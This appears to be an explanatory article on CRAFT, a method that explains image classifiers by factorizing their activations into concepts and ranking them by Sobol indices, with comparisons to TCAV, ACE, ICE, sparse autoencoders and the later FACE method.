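# CRAFT: explaining image classifiers by extracting concepts from their activations

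## The problem CRAFT addresses and the methods it builds on

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization for Explainability) is a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. It breaks the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer into a small set of recurring visual patterns, called concepts. It then estimates how much each concept matters to a category and marks where each one appears in a picture. Fel, Picard and colleagues described the method in *CRAFT* (2022) and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023.

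The paper opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, labelled the astronaut "shovel". A conventional heatmap colours the parts of the picture that most influenced this answer, but it doesn't show why those parts should suggest a shovel. CRAFT identified the two concepts that most influenced the decision and mapped where each appeared in the picture. The authors interpreted one concept as "dirt" and the other as "ski pants". Photographs of shovels often contain dirt or people in ski pants clearing snow from a driveway. The training photographs probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers.

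This explanation of the error is plausible and practical, since it identifies a correctable bias in the training photographs. But people supplied the words "dirt" and "ski pants". CRAFT itself produces groups of similar image fragments and numbers that go with them. Fel and colleagues concede that some groups are hard to label, and that labelling may let in confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects.

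### Classifiers, activations and heatmaps

A classifier such as ResNet-50 is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the pixels. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer computes for a given picture are its activations. Many networks also replace every negative activation with zero, an operation called ReLU. CRAFT needs this or a similar operation because it requires activations that are never negative. The last layer turns the penultimate layer's activations into one raw score per category, called a logit. A formula then converts the logits into probabilities, and the category with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

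Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the error on labelled examples, and the result is a very large set of numbers with no obvious meaning. Fel (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that such networks can reach high accuracy by learning shortcuts. Measuring accuracy alone will not reveal a shortcut if it also works on the test pictures.

Attribution methods have been the usual way to explain an image classifier's output. They score each part of the input by its influence on the output and draw the scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Some compute a gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when one pixel changes slightly. Others cover or alter parts of the picture and record how much the logit changes. Grad-CAM, the most popular, combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. It had more than 20,000 citations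 according to *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024).

### What people gain from heatmaps

Researchers began to test whether heatmaps help people understand a classifier. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers pictures that a network had misclassified and asked them to pick the network's wrong answer from five options. In the stricter of two experiments, workers without heatmaps chose correctly 73% of the time and workers with heatmaps 63%. Among the common types of error, the gap was largest when the wrong category looked like the right one (84% without heatmaps, 66% with them). Each worker in the heatmap group saw several kinds of map on one page, which may have affected the results, and the study doesn't show whether workers would have done better with a single good map.

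A more practical use of explanations is to catch the classifier's mistakes. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran studies with nearly 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When participants used the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Two of the four methods tested produced heatmaps and the other two matched parts of the picture to typical image patches, so the weakness is not limited to heatmaps.

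Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found a more favourable result on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The classifier alone was 81% accurate at judging whether its answers were correct, people who saw its confidence score were 85% accurate, and people who also saw a heatmap were 89% accurate. The study also tested a heatmap that marked the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. But across the full ImageNet test, which added images altered to fool the network, the attribution methods did not differ significantly from this heatmap. Three similar photographs from the training set helped people more than Grad-CAM did (76% against 73%). With dog breeds, a harder task for laypeople, teams of a person and a classifier did worse than the classifier alone, with or without heatmaps.

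*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) led most directly to CRAFT, and four of its authors later worked on CRAFT. The study tested six attribution methods on 1,150 people. Participants studied pictures together with the classifier's answers, and some also saw heatmaps. They then had to predict the classifier's answers on new pictures, all without heatmaps. The study defined utility as the accuracy of people who had learned with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of those who had learned without them, so a value of 1 means the heatmaps gave no benefit.

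The results depended heavily on the task. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass in the background, and Grad-CAM reached a utility of 1.34 on this task. Another distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and the best heatmaps reached 1.13. The third task used two ImageNet categories that the network often confused, kit fox and red fox, and no attribution method gave a significant benefit.

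Colin and colleagues investigated why the heatmaps failed for the foxes. The highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike, which set these heatmaps apart from the others. They were no less faithful to the network, by the usual measure, and no more complicated to look at. If a heatmap marks the ears of both foxes, a person still does not know whether the network responds to pointed ears, broad ears or something else about them. Colin and colleagues concluded that heatmaps convey "where" but not "what", and that some tasks require both. The losses that Shen and Huang measured on lookalike categories fit this idea, but it remained a hypothesis because the failure it explains comes from a single pair of categories.

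Later evidence is more favorable to heatmaps than the studies that motivated CRAFT. Müller reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found harm. The percentages overlap because many studies found more than one of these results. Heatmaps therefore help in some cases, as they did with the huskies, but not in all.

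### Concepts as directions among the activations

Methods that try to explain what a network responds to in a picture work with activations instead of pixels. The CRAFT paper splits the network in two at a chosen layer and writes f(x) = h(g(x)), where x is the picture, g computes the activations at that layer, and h computes the output from them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same people, swaps the letters g and h.

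Because g(x) is a list of p numbers, each image x corresponds to a point in a p-dimensional space. In this line of work, a concept is a direction in that space that should match something a person can recognize, such as stripes or a wheel. The vector that represents it is called a concept activation vector (CAV).

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced CAVs together with a procedure for using them, TCAV (Testing with CAVs). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the category "zebra". The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through g, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The CAV, v, is the vector at right angles to this boundary, on the striped side. With h_k for the logit of category k, TCAV computes a directional derivative for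 each zebra photograph:

S(x) = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra logit rises when the activations move a small step toward "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and reject concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

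They also compared TCAV directly with heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures with captions printed on them and separately determined whether the networks relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then tried to tell from heatmaps which of the two mattered more, and they were right 52% of the time, barely above chance. The TCAV scores closely matched the ground truth.

TCAV's drawback is that someone must first think of a concept and find example pictures of it. An analyst puzzled by the astronaut would be unlikely to start by collecting pictures of ski pants. Fel and colleagues also distrust the TCAV score because gradients in neural networks are noisy, and they get noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output.

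Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed the need for example pictures. Their method, ACE, takes photographs of one category (50 were enough in their tests) and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, computes its activations, and clusters segments with similar activations. After discarding outliers, ACE treats each cluster as a concept and gives it a TCAV score. On basketball photographs, ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball. The researchers then inspected 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. People also found the clusters coherent. They picked the odd segment out of six 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that humans had labelled.

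The CRAFT paper accepts ACE as proof that automatic concept discovery can work, but objects to its method. Clustering puts each segment into exactly one concept, although a fragment of a photograph may well show both a wheel and the road beneath it. Segments have irregular outlines, so ACE has to fill in the rest of the frame with a constant value, and the network may react to the filling. Removing outliers discards an unknown amount of information. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) had already raised the related objection that ACE provides no way to get from an explanation back to the network, so nobody can check how much of the network's behaviour the explanation preserves.

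Their own method, ICE, can convert concepts back into approximate activations. In the later layers of a convolutional network, the activations still form a grid, with one list of numbers for each region of the picture. ICE stacks the lists from all regions of all pictures into one large table and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries, a technique called non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). One small table holds the concepts, and the other records how strongly each concept is present in each region. Their product can go through the rest of the network in place of the real activations. With 30 or more concepts per category, this substitution reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%.

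ICE, which also uses NMF, is the method closest to CRAFT. The main difference Fel and colleagues stress is that ICE factorizes before spatial pooling and CRAFT factorizes after it. Pooling, the last step in many convolutional networks, averages the grid into a single list. They argue that factorizing before this step ties ICE's concepts to a location, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom can become two concepts. This objection has limits because ICE's table does not record which region a list came from, so the two patches of grass separate only if the network gives them different activations. A less debatable objection is that ACE and ICE both require the user to choose a layer in advance, and that layer may blend concepts that an earlier one keeps apart.

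### The authors of CRAFT and its four steps

Thomas Fel, Agustin Picard, Louis Béthune and Thibaut Boissin contributed equally to the CRAFT paper, with David Vigouroux, Julien Colin, Rémi Cadène and Thomas Serre as co-authors. Seven of the eight were affiliated with ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, and four with the Carney Institute for Brain Science at Brown University. Fel also worked for SNCF, the French national railway. The work was part of DEEL, a research project on dependable and explainable machine learning, and received funding from ANITI and two American agencies.

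Fel, whose thesis Serre supervised, recounts that the group responded to the disappointing tests of heatmaps in two ways. Some of its work tried to train networks to rely on the same features as people. CRAFT came from the suspicion that the networks might be left as they are and that the explanations had to carry more information.

CRAFT has four steps. It first cuts photographs that the network assigns to one category into rectangular crops, computes their activations, and uses NMF to express them as mixtures of a few concepts. It then subdivides any concept that people find hard to understand by applying NMF again, at an earlier layer, to the crops where that concept is strongest. Next it ranks the concepts by their total Sobol index, which measures how much the network's output varies when the amount of a concept varies. Finally it locates each concept in a given picture with a separate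 heatmap.

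## How CRAFT finds concepts, and how this compares with sparse autoencoders

### From photographs to a table of activations

CRAFT explains one category at a time. For "chain saw", the analyst gathers the photographs that the network classifies as chain saws, whatever their labels. Fel and colleagues stress this choice because the explanation should describe the network, not the people who labelled the data. Keeping only correctly classified photographs would exclude mistakes like the astronaut and hide the biases they reveal.

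CRAFT then takes random rectangular crops from these photographs and enlarges each to the network's input size. Unlike ACE's irregular segments, rectangular crops leave no blank areas to fill. They also resemble the network's training images, since developers now routinely train on cropped and recombined pictures. But a crop often contains more than one thing, so the next step has to separate them.

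Each crop passes through the first part of the network, g. In a convolutional network, CRAFT then pools the grid of activations into a single list of p numbers. It stacks the results for n crops into a table A with n rows and p columns.

### The factorization

NMF approximates A with two smaller tables, U and W, by solving

min ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The expression between the bars is the reconstruction error, and its squared norm is the sum of its squared entries. W is a p × r matrix whose columns are the CAVs, which together form the concept bank. U is an n × r matrix whose entries, the concept coefficients, give the amount of each concept in each crop. The user chooses r, which was 25 in all the paper's experiments.

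Suppose that a layer computes only three numbers and that the bank holds two CAVs, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (4, 1, 3) is exactly 2 of the first plus 1 of the second:

2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 1, 3)

Its row in U is therefore (2, 1). Real crops seldom fit this well. For a crop with activations (5, 3, 1), the best coefficients are again 2 and 1, but the reconstruction differs from the activations by (1, 2, −2). When the bank is fixed, finding the best coefficients is a non-negative least squares problem, which is easy to solve. CRAFT solves this problem to describe any new image, including a whole photograph, in terms of the concepts it has found.

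To see what a concept looks like, the analyst looks at the crops with the highest coefficients for it. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues interpreted the main concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Not allowing negative numbers makes concepts easier to interpret. Without this constraint, the method could describe a crop as a large amount of blade minus some tree trunk, which is hard to picture. The constraint also tends to make many entries zero, so each crop needs fewer concepts.

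This ban is why CRAFT needs activations that are never negative. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general, so CRAFT approximates it. It solves for U with W fixed, then for W with U fixed, and repeats. The error never rises, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is the best only among nearby ones.

Even a solution with no error may not be the only one. In the small example, we can replace the second CAV with the sum of both, (2, 1, 2). The crop (4, 1, 3) is then 1 of the first plus 1 of the new one, still with no error. The same replacement works for every crop that contains at least as much of the first concept as of the second. If the first CAV stood for a wheel and the second for a road, we could not tell from the data whether the second concept is "road" or "wheel on a road".

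Fel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report low variance between runs. They base this on repeated measurements of how the network's output changes as they remove or add concepts. Two runs could produce similar measurements and still divide the activations differently.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

A concept may also be unclear because the network has already merged several things by the chosen layer. A classifier's last step can only separate categories with flat boundaries, so training pulls each category's activations together in the late layers.

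CRAFT can break an unclear concept into sub-concepts by recursion. It selects the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and runs NMF again on this smaller table. The new CAVs are the sub-concepts. The analyst can repeat the procedure on any of them, which produces a hierarchy for each category. Fel and colleagues point out that ACE and ICE already perform one such step, since they take pictures that the network groups together at its output and decompose them at an earlier layer.

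CRAFT presents recursion as an automatic way to find the right level of detail, but a person still has to decide which concepts are unclear. The fixed 10% cutoff for selecting crops is also crude. If a concept appears in only 2% of the crops, most of the selected crops will contain little of it. The second factorization has to account for everything in those crops, including things unrelated to the original concept. Participants in the paper's own tests did find the sub-concepts somewhat more coherent than the original concepts.

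The group's later work suggests using the last layer alone. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet-50 and scored them on measures such as how accurately the concepts reconstruct the activations and how consistently the method finds the same ones. The last block tended to score best, and the paper then uses NMF at the penultimate layer without recursion.

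The two findings are compatible because none of the measures tests whether people can recognize a concept or whether it mixes several things. The merging that recursion is meant to undo may even improve the scores, since activations that have converged are easier to reconstruct from a few vectors. The last layer is a sensible default, but these results don't show that its concepts are the clearest.

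### One problem under four constraints

The same follow-up treats ACE, ICE and CRAFT as forms of dictionary learning, the task of finding a set of vectors whose combinations reconstruct the activations. All three minimize the same error, ‖A − UVᵀ‖², but place different constraints on U and V. Here V is the concept bank, written W in the CRAFT paper. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that reconstruct activations from a few active units, fit the same formula.

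Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet categories. The table gives their results for the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. Relative error is the size of the reconstruction error as a fraction of the size of the activations. To measure stability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the data, paired each concept with its closest match and measured how much the two concepts in each pair differed. Lower is better for both measures.

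| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Sparsity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concept vectors are at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF (CRAFT, ICE) | No negative entries in U or V | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means clustering (ACE) | One concept per crop | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| SAE | A network computes U, with at most K non-zero coefficients per crop | – | – | – |

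The paper's text defines sparsity as the proportion of coefficients that are not zero, but the column appears to count zeros. K-means gives each crop exactly one concept, so 19 of its 20 coefficients are zero, which matches the reported value of 0.95. If so, NMF's 0.44 means that a typical crop uses about 11 of the 20 concepts rather than just a few. NMF was sparser on the other two networks tested (0.68 and 0.64).

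PCA had the lowest error, as theory predicts, because no method can reconstruct the activations better with the same number of vectors. But its concepts changed most between subsets, and its reconstructions can contain negative values that the network would never produce. PCA's concepts are also based on variation, so it may miss a dog's head if every picture of the category contains one. K-means gave the most stable concepts but cannot represent a crop as a mixture of them. NMF lost little accuracy compared with PCA and was much more stable, which supports Fel and colleagues' case for it as a compromise. All three still had large errors. NMF's average was slightly worse than the relative error of about 0.51 for the crop (5, 3, 1) in the earlier example.

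The last row is empty because the paper did not score an SAE. It used one only for a visual comparison on the category "rabbit", and that SAE had just ten concepts.

### What sparse autoencoders gain and lose

SAEs have since become the most widely used methods in this family. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, traces them to decades of earlier work on dictionary learning.

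The encoder of an SAE computes coefficients by multiplying the activations by learned weights, adding an offset, and setting most of the results to zero. One common type, the TopK SAE, keeps only the K largest coefficients. The decoder multiplies the coefficients by the dictionary to reconstruct the activations. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error. Once trained, an SAE computes the coefficients of a new image in one pass, whereas CRAFT solves a small optimization problem for each one.

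The main practical advantage of SAEs is that they scale to larger datasets, because they learn from small batches of data while the usual NMF algorithms work on the whole table at once. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. DINOv2 divides a picture into small patches and computes a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. ImageNet yielded more than 250 million tokens, and training went through them 50 times.

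CRAFT builds a separate concept bank for each category, so grass under a golf ball and grass under a lawn mower would be two unrelated concepts. An SAE can learn a single, larger dictionary for the whole network and show which concepts several categories share. CRAFT's 25 concepts per category are easier to inspect, and they may be all an analyst needs to investigate one category.

SAEs also accept negative activations, which ordinary NMF does not, so Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with two variants of NMF. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the concept vectors but not in the coefficients. Convex-NMF builds each concept vector as a weighted average of data points. With 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, a TopK SAE accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the activations, semi-NMF for 67.4% and convex-NMF for 55.5%. This is strong evidence for using SAEs as large concept dictionaries for a whole network,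 but weaker evidence about CRAFT, which applies standard NMF to pooled crops from one category.

The ranking reversed for stability. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and matched the resulting concepts as closely as possible. Higher scores are better here, unlike in the 2023 table, and a score of 1 means identical dictionaries. Semi-NMF scored 0.925 and convex-NMF 0.933, but the TopK SAE scored 0.542. In one comparison, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run.

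Fel and colleagues suggest, as a rough reading, that half the concepts reappear in a rerun and the other half are new. The same average could also arise if every concept in the dictionary had shifted considerably. Either way, an analyst who names a concept in one run can't count on finding it in the next.

### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its concept vectors anywhere in activation space, even in directions that no real image produces. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE addresses this by requiring each vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Using every token's activation would be impractical, so they first condense the activations into 32,000 cluster centres with K-means. A relaxed version also lets each vector deviate from its average by a small, limited amount.

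The relaxed SAE explained 89.3% of the variance and had a stability of 0.927. It nearly matched the TopK SAE in reconstruction and was about as stable as the two NMF variants. Some of the stability may come from the set-up, because the paper's pseudocode initialises every dictionary with a fixed selection of the cluster centres. If the four runs used the same centres, they also shared a starting point.

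Two further tests went beyond repeatability. The first measured how closely the dictionary matches the directions that a classifier's final layer uses to recognize its categories (1 is a perfect match). With the largest dictionaries on a ResNet, the relaxed SAE scored up to 0.62 and the TopK SAE 0.31. In the second, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object received its own concept. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE reached 95% accuracy, semi-NMF 83% and the TopK SAE 81%. The dictionaries in this test had only 9 to 20 concepts, about the size of a CRAFT bank, and at that size the TopK SAE had no advantage over semi-NMF.

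### Whether a concept is a single direction

CRAFT and ordinary SAEs both treat a concept as one direction in activation space, with one number for how much of it is present. Work on language models suggests that this can be useful. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to activations inside Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They labelled each direction from the texts that activated it most, then amplified it while the model generated text. The semi-NMF directions steered the text towards the intended concept better than directions from published SAEs did, and were about as good as the SAE directions at detecting the concept in new sentences.

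Shafran and colleagues also found that the directions for different weekdays shared a core group of neurons, and that each day also had some neurons of its own. When they applied semi-NMF again, this time to the directions, specific concepts such as JavaScript and Python merged into "programming". CRAFT's recursion goes the other way, from a broad concept to narrower ones.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, tested the assumption on DINOv2 using a stabilized SAE with 32,000 concepts, at most eight of them active per token. Many of the concepts' directions clustered together, rather than lying nearly at right angles to one another as the usual theory behind SAEs predicts. Some concepts formed opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. Since the coefficients can't be negative, the dictionary needs two entries for what may be a single scale.

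Fel and colleagues propose that a concept is better understood as a landmark or a bounded region. A token would then be a sum of several blends of landmarks, for example one that places it among animals and another that places it among colours. They found that blends of ten landmarks per image could reconstruct its tokens at least as well as the SAE. However, the landmarks were fitted to each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images, and they call their evidence preliminary. They also prove that, if the proposal is right, the activations of one layer generally don't determine a unique set of concepts. They suggest looking for the missing information in earlier layers, which gives a new reason for CRAFT's move to an earlier layer.

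*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to representing each concept as a single direction. Its method gives each concept a block of several directions. The size of the block's contribution indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which version is present. The paper first tests this on artificial data made by adding up points from known curves and surfaces. The block methods recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each component, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data followed the model that the blocks assume, so this shows only that the method works when the assumption holds.

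Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so for real networks Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe the activations to a given accuracy. This total includes the bits that specify which concepts are active and their coefficients. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when a block had room for 16 directions, its concept occupied about three on average.

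For example, InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that detect curves, each within a limited range of orientations. SAEs also divide the curves among many features. A single block covered every orientation and represented the angle as a position on a continuous loop. CRAFT has only one coefficient per concept, so it would have to split such a loop among several CAVs, and the factorization, not the network, would determine the boundaries between them.

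## How CRAFT ranks concepts, and whether the ranking is faithful

### Why a well-reconstructed concept may not matter

NMF finds vectors that rebuild the activations, regardless of how the rest of the network uses those activations. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. A "grass" concept may be needed to rebuild the activations, yet the network might recognize the dog just as well without it.

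The small bank from the earlier example, with the CAVs (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), shows how this can happen. Suppose the last layer computes the logit with weights (1, 1, −1). Each unit of the first concept then adds 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 to the logit, and each unit of the second adds 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The crop (4, 1, 3) contains 2 units of the first concept and 1 of the second, so its logit is 2. If we remove the second concept, the activations become (4, 0, 2), which is a worse reconstruction, but the logit is still 2.

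CRAFT measures each concept's importance in a separate step, because people who recognize grass in a group of image crops may assume that the network relies on it even if it doesn't.

### The total Sobol index

The measure comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how changes in a model's inputs affect its output. CRAFT starts with the concept coefficients u = (u₁, …, u_r) of a crop and draws a mask M, a list of r random numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each coefficient by the matching number, so every concept keeps somewhere between none and all of its original amount. It then rebuilds the activations from the reduced coefficients and runs the remaining layers, h, to get an output Y:

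Y = h((u ⊙ M)Wᵀ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Many masks give many outputs, and the variance of these outputs, V(Y), measures how much they spread. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of this variance that involves concept i:

Sᵢ = E[V(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / V(Y)

Here M₋ᵢ stands for all the numbers in the mask except the i-th. The inner variance measures how much the output changes when only concept i varies, and E averages this over the possible values of M₋ᵢ. An index of 0 means changing the concept never changes the output.

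The index is called "total" because it includes interactions between concepts. Suppose that a network responds to a wheel only if there is also a road, so that its output is M₁ × M₂. Each concept alone then accounts for 3/7 of the variance, and the remaining 1/7 comes from their interaction. Both total indices include this 1/7, so each is 4/7. Total indices can therefore add up to more than 1.

Fel and colleagues estimate the index with the Jansen estimator, which averages half the squared difference between the model's outputs for pairs of masks that differ only in the number for concept i. The masks come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the range of possible values more evenly than random draws and so needs fewer samples. The experiments in *A Holistic Approach* used 32 base masks. With 25 concepts, this requires more than 800 runs of the remaining layers, which takes little compute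 when only one layer remains.

Unlike the TCAV score, the index needs no gradients, and it covers the whole range from a concept's absence to its full amount. But the masks vary each concept independently, so if the engine and blade of a chain saw nearly always appear together, many masks will produce combinations that real photographs rarely contain. The index also can't distinguish concepts that raise the output from those that lower it, because variance has no sign.

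### The ranking at the last layer

The missing sign matters most clearly at the penultimate layer, where we can calculate the index exactly. Let vᵢ be the CAV of concept i and w the weights that the last layer uses for the category. The contribution of concept i to the logit is cᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ · w), and the logit is the sum of all contributions plus a constant. Under the masks, the output becomes

Y = c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c_rM_r + constant

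The masks' numbers are independent and all have the same variance, 1/12. Concept i therefore adds cᵢ²/12 to the variance of Y. There are no interactions, and the index reduces to

Sᵢ = cᵢ² / Σcⱼ²

If three concepts contribute 3, 1 and −2 to the logit, the squared contributions are 9, 1 and 4. Dividing each by their sum, 14, gives indices of 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29. The concept that counts against the category ranks second, ahead of one that counts for it. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so a concept that contributes three times as much as another gets nine times the index.

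Whether this ranking is wrong depends on its purpose. An analyst who wants to know which concepts affect the logit most needs to know about the −2. But the list would mislead someone who reads it as the network's reasons for answering "chain saw", because the third concept is a reason against that answer. NMF doesn't prevent such cases, because it keeps the CAVs and coefficients non-negative but doesn't constrain the last layer's weights, which can have either sign.

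In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues treat each importance score as an attribution method applied to concepts instead of pixels. To compare the scores, they adapt two tests used for attribution methods. Concept deletion removes concepts one at a time, most important first, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. Concept insertion starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

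They prove that four scores give the best possible results on both tests at the penultimate layer:

- Gradient×Input multiplies each coefficient by the gradient of the logit with respect to it.
- Integrated Gradients does the same with gradients collected along a path from zero to the actual coefficients.
- Occlusion removes one concept and records the drop in the logit.
- RISE averages the output over random masks that leave the concept fully present.

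When the last step is linear, all four rank the concepts by their contributions cᵢ. The best set of n concepts to insert is then the n with the largest contributions, so adding the next largest each time is optimal at every step. The theorem extends to any score that preserves this order, meaning that concept i scores at least as high as concept j whenever cᵢ ≥ cⱼ.

The Sobol index meets this condition if no contribution is negative, because squaring non-negative numbers keeps them in order. With one negative contribution, it meets the condition only if that contribution is no larger in size than any of the others. With two unequal negative contributions, it never meets the condition, because the more harmful of the two gets the higher index.

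In the example, the logit without the constant is 2 before any concepts are deleted. Deleting concepts in the order of their contributions takes it to −1, then −2, then 0, while the Sobol order takes it to −1, then 1, then 0. For insertion, the order of contributions is again the best and gives 3, then 4, then 2, while the Sobol order gives 3, then 1, then 2.

A third test in the same paper, C-μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts and correlates the change in the output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores. The same four methods reach a correlation of 1 at the penultimate layer. The Sobol index generally does not, even when every contribution is positive, because it squares the contributions. Fel and colleagues switched from the Sobol index to Integrated Gradients for the rest of their analysis.

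### The original tests of the ranking

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol index with the TCAV score, the fraction of pictures for which a small increase in the concept raises the logit. They ran concept deletion and insertion on a ResNet-50, using 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and five random seeds. Ranking by Sobol index gave steeper curves on both tests than ranking by TCAV score. The. result held when they replaced NMF with PCA or either of two other factorizations, so the advantage does not depend on how CRAFT finds its concepts.

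However, the TCAV score may have been a weak baseline. At the penultimate layer, the gradient of the logit is the same for every picture, so a concept's TCAV score is 1 if the concept raises the logit and 0 if it lowers it, and many concepts tie. At earlier layers the score can fall between 0 and 1, but it still depends only on the direction of an effect, not its size. Occlusion or Gradient×Input would have been a harder comparison.

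Deletion is also not an independent test of the Sobol index, because both procedures start from the same concepts, reduce their coefficients towards zero, rebuild the activations and measure the change in the output. Scores based on perturbing concepts therefore have an advantage in this test. The overlap is clearest for occlusion, whose score for a concept is the result of the first step of a deletion test that removes that concept first.

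The deletion test can still expose a bad ranking, because the Sobol index summarizes many partial, simultaneous reductions and might not have predicted what happens when concepts are removed completely, one after another. The example with −2 shows that this prediction can fail. But the test can't reveal errors it shares with the Sobol index. If the concepts leave out something the network uses, the rebuilt activations lack it from the start, so neither procedure can detect the omission.

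Fel and colleagues also tested CRAFT after replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. If an explanation looks the same after this change, it can't depend on what the network learned. They extracted the three most important concepts for "chain saw" from a randomized ResNet-50. The crops were grouped mainly by colour, unlike those from the trained network, so they concluded that CRAFT passes the test.

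This is reasonable evidence that the concepts depend on training, although it consists of pictures for one category with no numerical measure. It barely tests the ranking, because a method that extracted the same concepts but ranked them in the wrong order would also pass.

### When the rebuilt activations change the prediction

CRAFT's ranking can only be as faithful as the reconstructed activations it works on. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took photographs that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, and ran the rest of the network to see whether its answer changed. For the "train" category of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the network still classified only 40% of the photographs correctly.

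The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the closest reconstruction of the crop (5, 3, 1) was (4, 1, 3). With the weights (1, 1, −1), the original activations give a logit of 7 and the reconstruction gives 2. NMF penalizes errors equally in all directions, but the last layer is much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

FACE adds a penalty to the factorization:

min ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ)), with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

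The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Here it compares the probabilities computed from the network's logits for the original activations with those for the rebuilt ones. Unlike a small reconstruction error, a small KL divergence guarantees that the predicted probabilities stay close to the original ones. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

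On ten ImageNet categories with ResNet-34, FACE scored higher than CRAFT on both deletion (0.891 against 0.752) and insertion (0.969 against 0.932). Higher is better for both, since Bhusal and colleagues measure deletion by the area above the network's accuracy curve. FACE's reconstruction error was slightly higher (0.497 against 0.451). Both methods ranked their concepts by Sobol index, so the difference comes from the concepts, not the ranking method.

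It is less clear whether the penalty caused the improvement. On ImageNet, the average KL divergence fell only from 0.240 to 0.220. In a separate experiment that varied the penalty's weight, λ, the divergence was 0.302 at every value tested from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher at all larger values. A penalty multiplied by 10⁻²⁵ has practically no effect, so the same result at 10⁻⁵, the weight used for ImageNet in other experiments, suggests that the penalty had little effect at that weight either.

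The starting point of the optimization strongly affected the results. For the category "golf", FACE had a deletion score of 0.39 when it started from random matrices and 0.92 when it started from a standard approximation of the activations. FACE also uses a different factorization algorithm from CRAFT, so some of its advantage may come from the optimization.

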